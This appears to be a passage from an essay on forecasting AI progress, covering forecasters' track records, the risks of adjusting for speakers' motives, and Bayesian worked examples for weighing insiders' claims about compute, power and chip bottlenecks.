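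Forecasters did better on AI benchmarks in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median forecast close on four benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of computer security skills. Epoch AI suspects the Cybench forecast was too low partly because people reasoned from how hard the test looked instead of extending the existing trend. Forecasters can make the same mistake with bottleneck claims, because a named obstacle is vivid and easily given more weight than a decade of steady growth.

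The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of AI experts every month, and its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic difference between the forecasts of industry professionals and those of the other experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of laboratory heads' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

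The leaders may turn out to be closer to the truth. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. OpenAI published a solution to one of them in September 2026, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). An expert who discounted everything the laboratories said about AI because of their interests would have done badly on that question.

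In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu recalls reviewing futurists' predictions in 2022 and finding that even well-respected futurists had generally been wrong in both their predictions and their reasoning. They were wrong even though they had no company to promote.

### Why guessing at motives can mislead

Psychological explanations for a forecast are easy to invent and hard to disprove. Ajeya Cotra's early estimate of when AI would match human abilities fell in the 2050s and came to look much too late. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had pushed her toward a respectable-sounding date. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replied that looking into it had made him believe this less. He said the main error was her figure for the speed of algorithmic progress, which came from the only study of the subject at the time. The reader answered that she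 had later changed several other assumptions too, so she had some room to choose, but conceded that the theory was "worryingly difficult to properly falsify".

Another reader had repeatedly tried adjusting forecasts for the speaker's supposed motives, and found the practice easy to justify but "actively misleading". This is only one person's experience, but it suggests a sensible limit. A forecaster can use what a company sells and buys, which is public, but adjusting for what its chief executive secretly believes or hopes mostly adds the forecaster's own prejudices.

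### Turning a claim into a probability

An insider's claim that an input will slow AI is useful evidence for a forecaster only if insiders make that claim more often when it is true than when it is false. Similarly, a positive medical test is evidence of illness only if sick people test positive more often than healthy people do.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that an input will noticeably slow the growth of training compute over the next two years. Suppose too that insiders would publicly name the input 80% of the time if it were going to slow growth, and 50% of the time if it were not. Out of 100 such situations, insiders would name the input in 24 of the 30 where it slows growth and in 35 of the 70 where it does not. They would be right in 24 of those 59 cases, so hearing the claim should raise the forecaster's estimate from 30% to about 41%.

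Now suppose someone names the input against their own interest, as a chipmaker would if it told customers they can't power any more chips. People rarely do this, so the forecaster might expect such a claim 40% of the time if the input were going to slow growth and 10% of the time if it were not. That gives 12 correct claims and 7 false ones, and the forecast rises to 63%.

| What happens | Cases where the input will slow growth (of 30) | Cases where it won't (of 70) | New forecast |
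|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders name the input | 24 | 35 | 41% |
| Insiders don't name it | 6 | 35 | 15% |
| Someone names it against their interest | 12 | 7 | 63% |

The statement against interest is stronger evidence than the ordinary one, even though it is less likely to be made when the input will slow growth. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often a statement is made when the input will slow growth than when it won't. That ratio is 4 to 1 for the statement against interest and 1.6 to 1 for the ordinary one. In an example from finance cited by Mehran and Stulz, investors learned more from a "hold" rating when the analyst's bank had sold the company's shares, plausibly because such analysts used "hold" to avoid saying "sell".

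Silence is evidence too. If insiders would normally complain about an input and nobody does, the forecast should fall by half.

These rates are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. The table of past claims suggests that the 50% is too low. Insiders have named one input after another while AI progress continued, so they may well name a harmless shortage 70% of the time. In that case, an ordinary claim would raise the forecast only from 30% to 33%. The record also gives some reason to start below 30%.

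None of the eleven insider claims in the table is a clear statement against the speaker's own interest. Nadella's comes closest, because he admitted that Microsoft could not use chips it had paid for, but the admission also helped Microsoft with its investors. In November 2024, according to TIME, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said that added computing power was no longer bringing the same improvements. An end to scaling could hurt a firm that invests in technology, but it could also help one that invests in start-ups, which Narayanan and colleagues argue could then compete with the largest companies on more even terms.

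### Why several similar claims add little

Insiders in the same position usually see the same thing, so three of them naming the same input is weaker evidence than three independent claims. With the rates above, three fully independent claims would raise the forecast from 30% to 64%. Suppose instead that once one cloud company has named an input, the next two would each agree 95% of the time if the claim were true and 90% of the time if it were false. The three claims together would then raise the forecast only to 43%, barely more than one claim would.

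The claims since 2023 overlap in this way. Altman, Musk and the cloud executives who spoke to Pascal were all waiting for GPUs from Nvidia. Zuckerberg, Nadella and Musk were all trying to open large data centers while transformers and grid connections were slow to arrive. Some speakers also repeat other people's claims, as Wei did with his customers' view of silicon and Intel's Lip-Bu Tan did with the memory makers' date. A newspaper reader could easily count each of these repeated claims twice.

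Agreement is much stronger evidence when the speakers would gain from different answers. A turbine maker that says chips are the limit gives customers a reason to buy fewer turbines, so its claim would add a good deal to the same claim from TSMC. Prices and delivery times can also add new evidence if they come from someone other than the speaker.

### Questions to ask about a new claim

When someone names the next bottleneck, a forecaster can learn a lot about the claim by asking a few questions before changing any estimates.

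- What exactly is short? "Power" has meant power plants, transformers, permits and finished buildings, and each takes a different time to fix.
- What does the shortage hold back: serving customers, training or research?
- Whose shortage is it: one company's, one country's or the whole industry's?
- Is there a date, and does it depend only on things the speaker controls, such as the opening of a factory? Either way, it needs a wider range than the speaker is likely to give.
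- How often would this person say the same thing if the shortage were harmless? Suppliers talk about strong demand in most years.
- Do prices, waiting times and deliveries agree, and do they concern the same product? Rents for old GPUs can fall while new ones are sold out.
- What would buyers do if the shortage lasted, how much would it cost and how long would it take? An input that makes up a small share of the cost of a data center rarely stops a rich buyer for long, unless there is only one supplier.
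- Has someone in the same position already said this? If so, the claim has probably already moved the forecast as far as it should.
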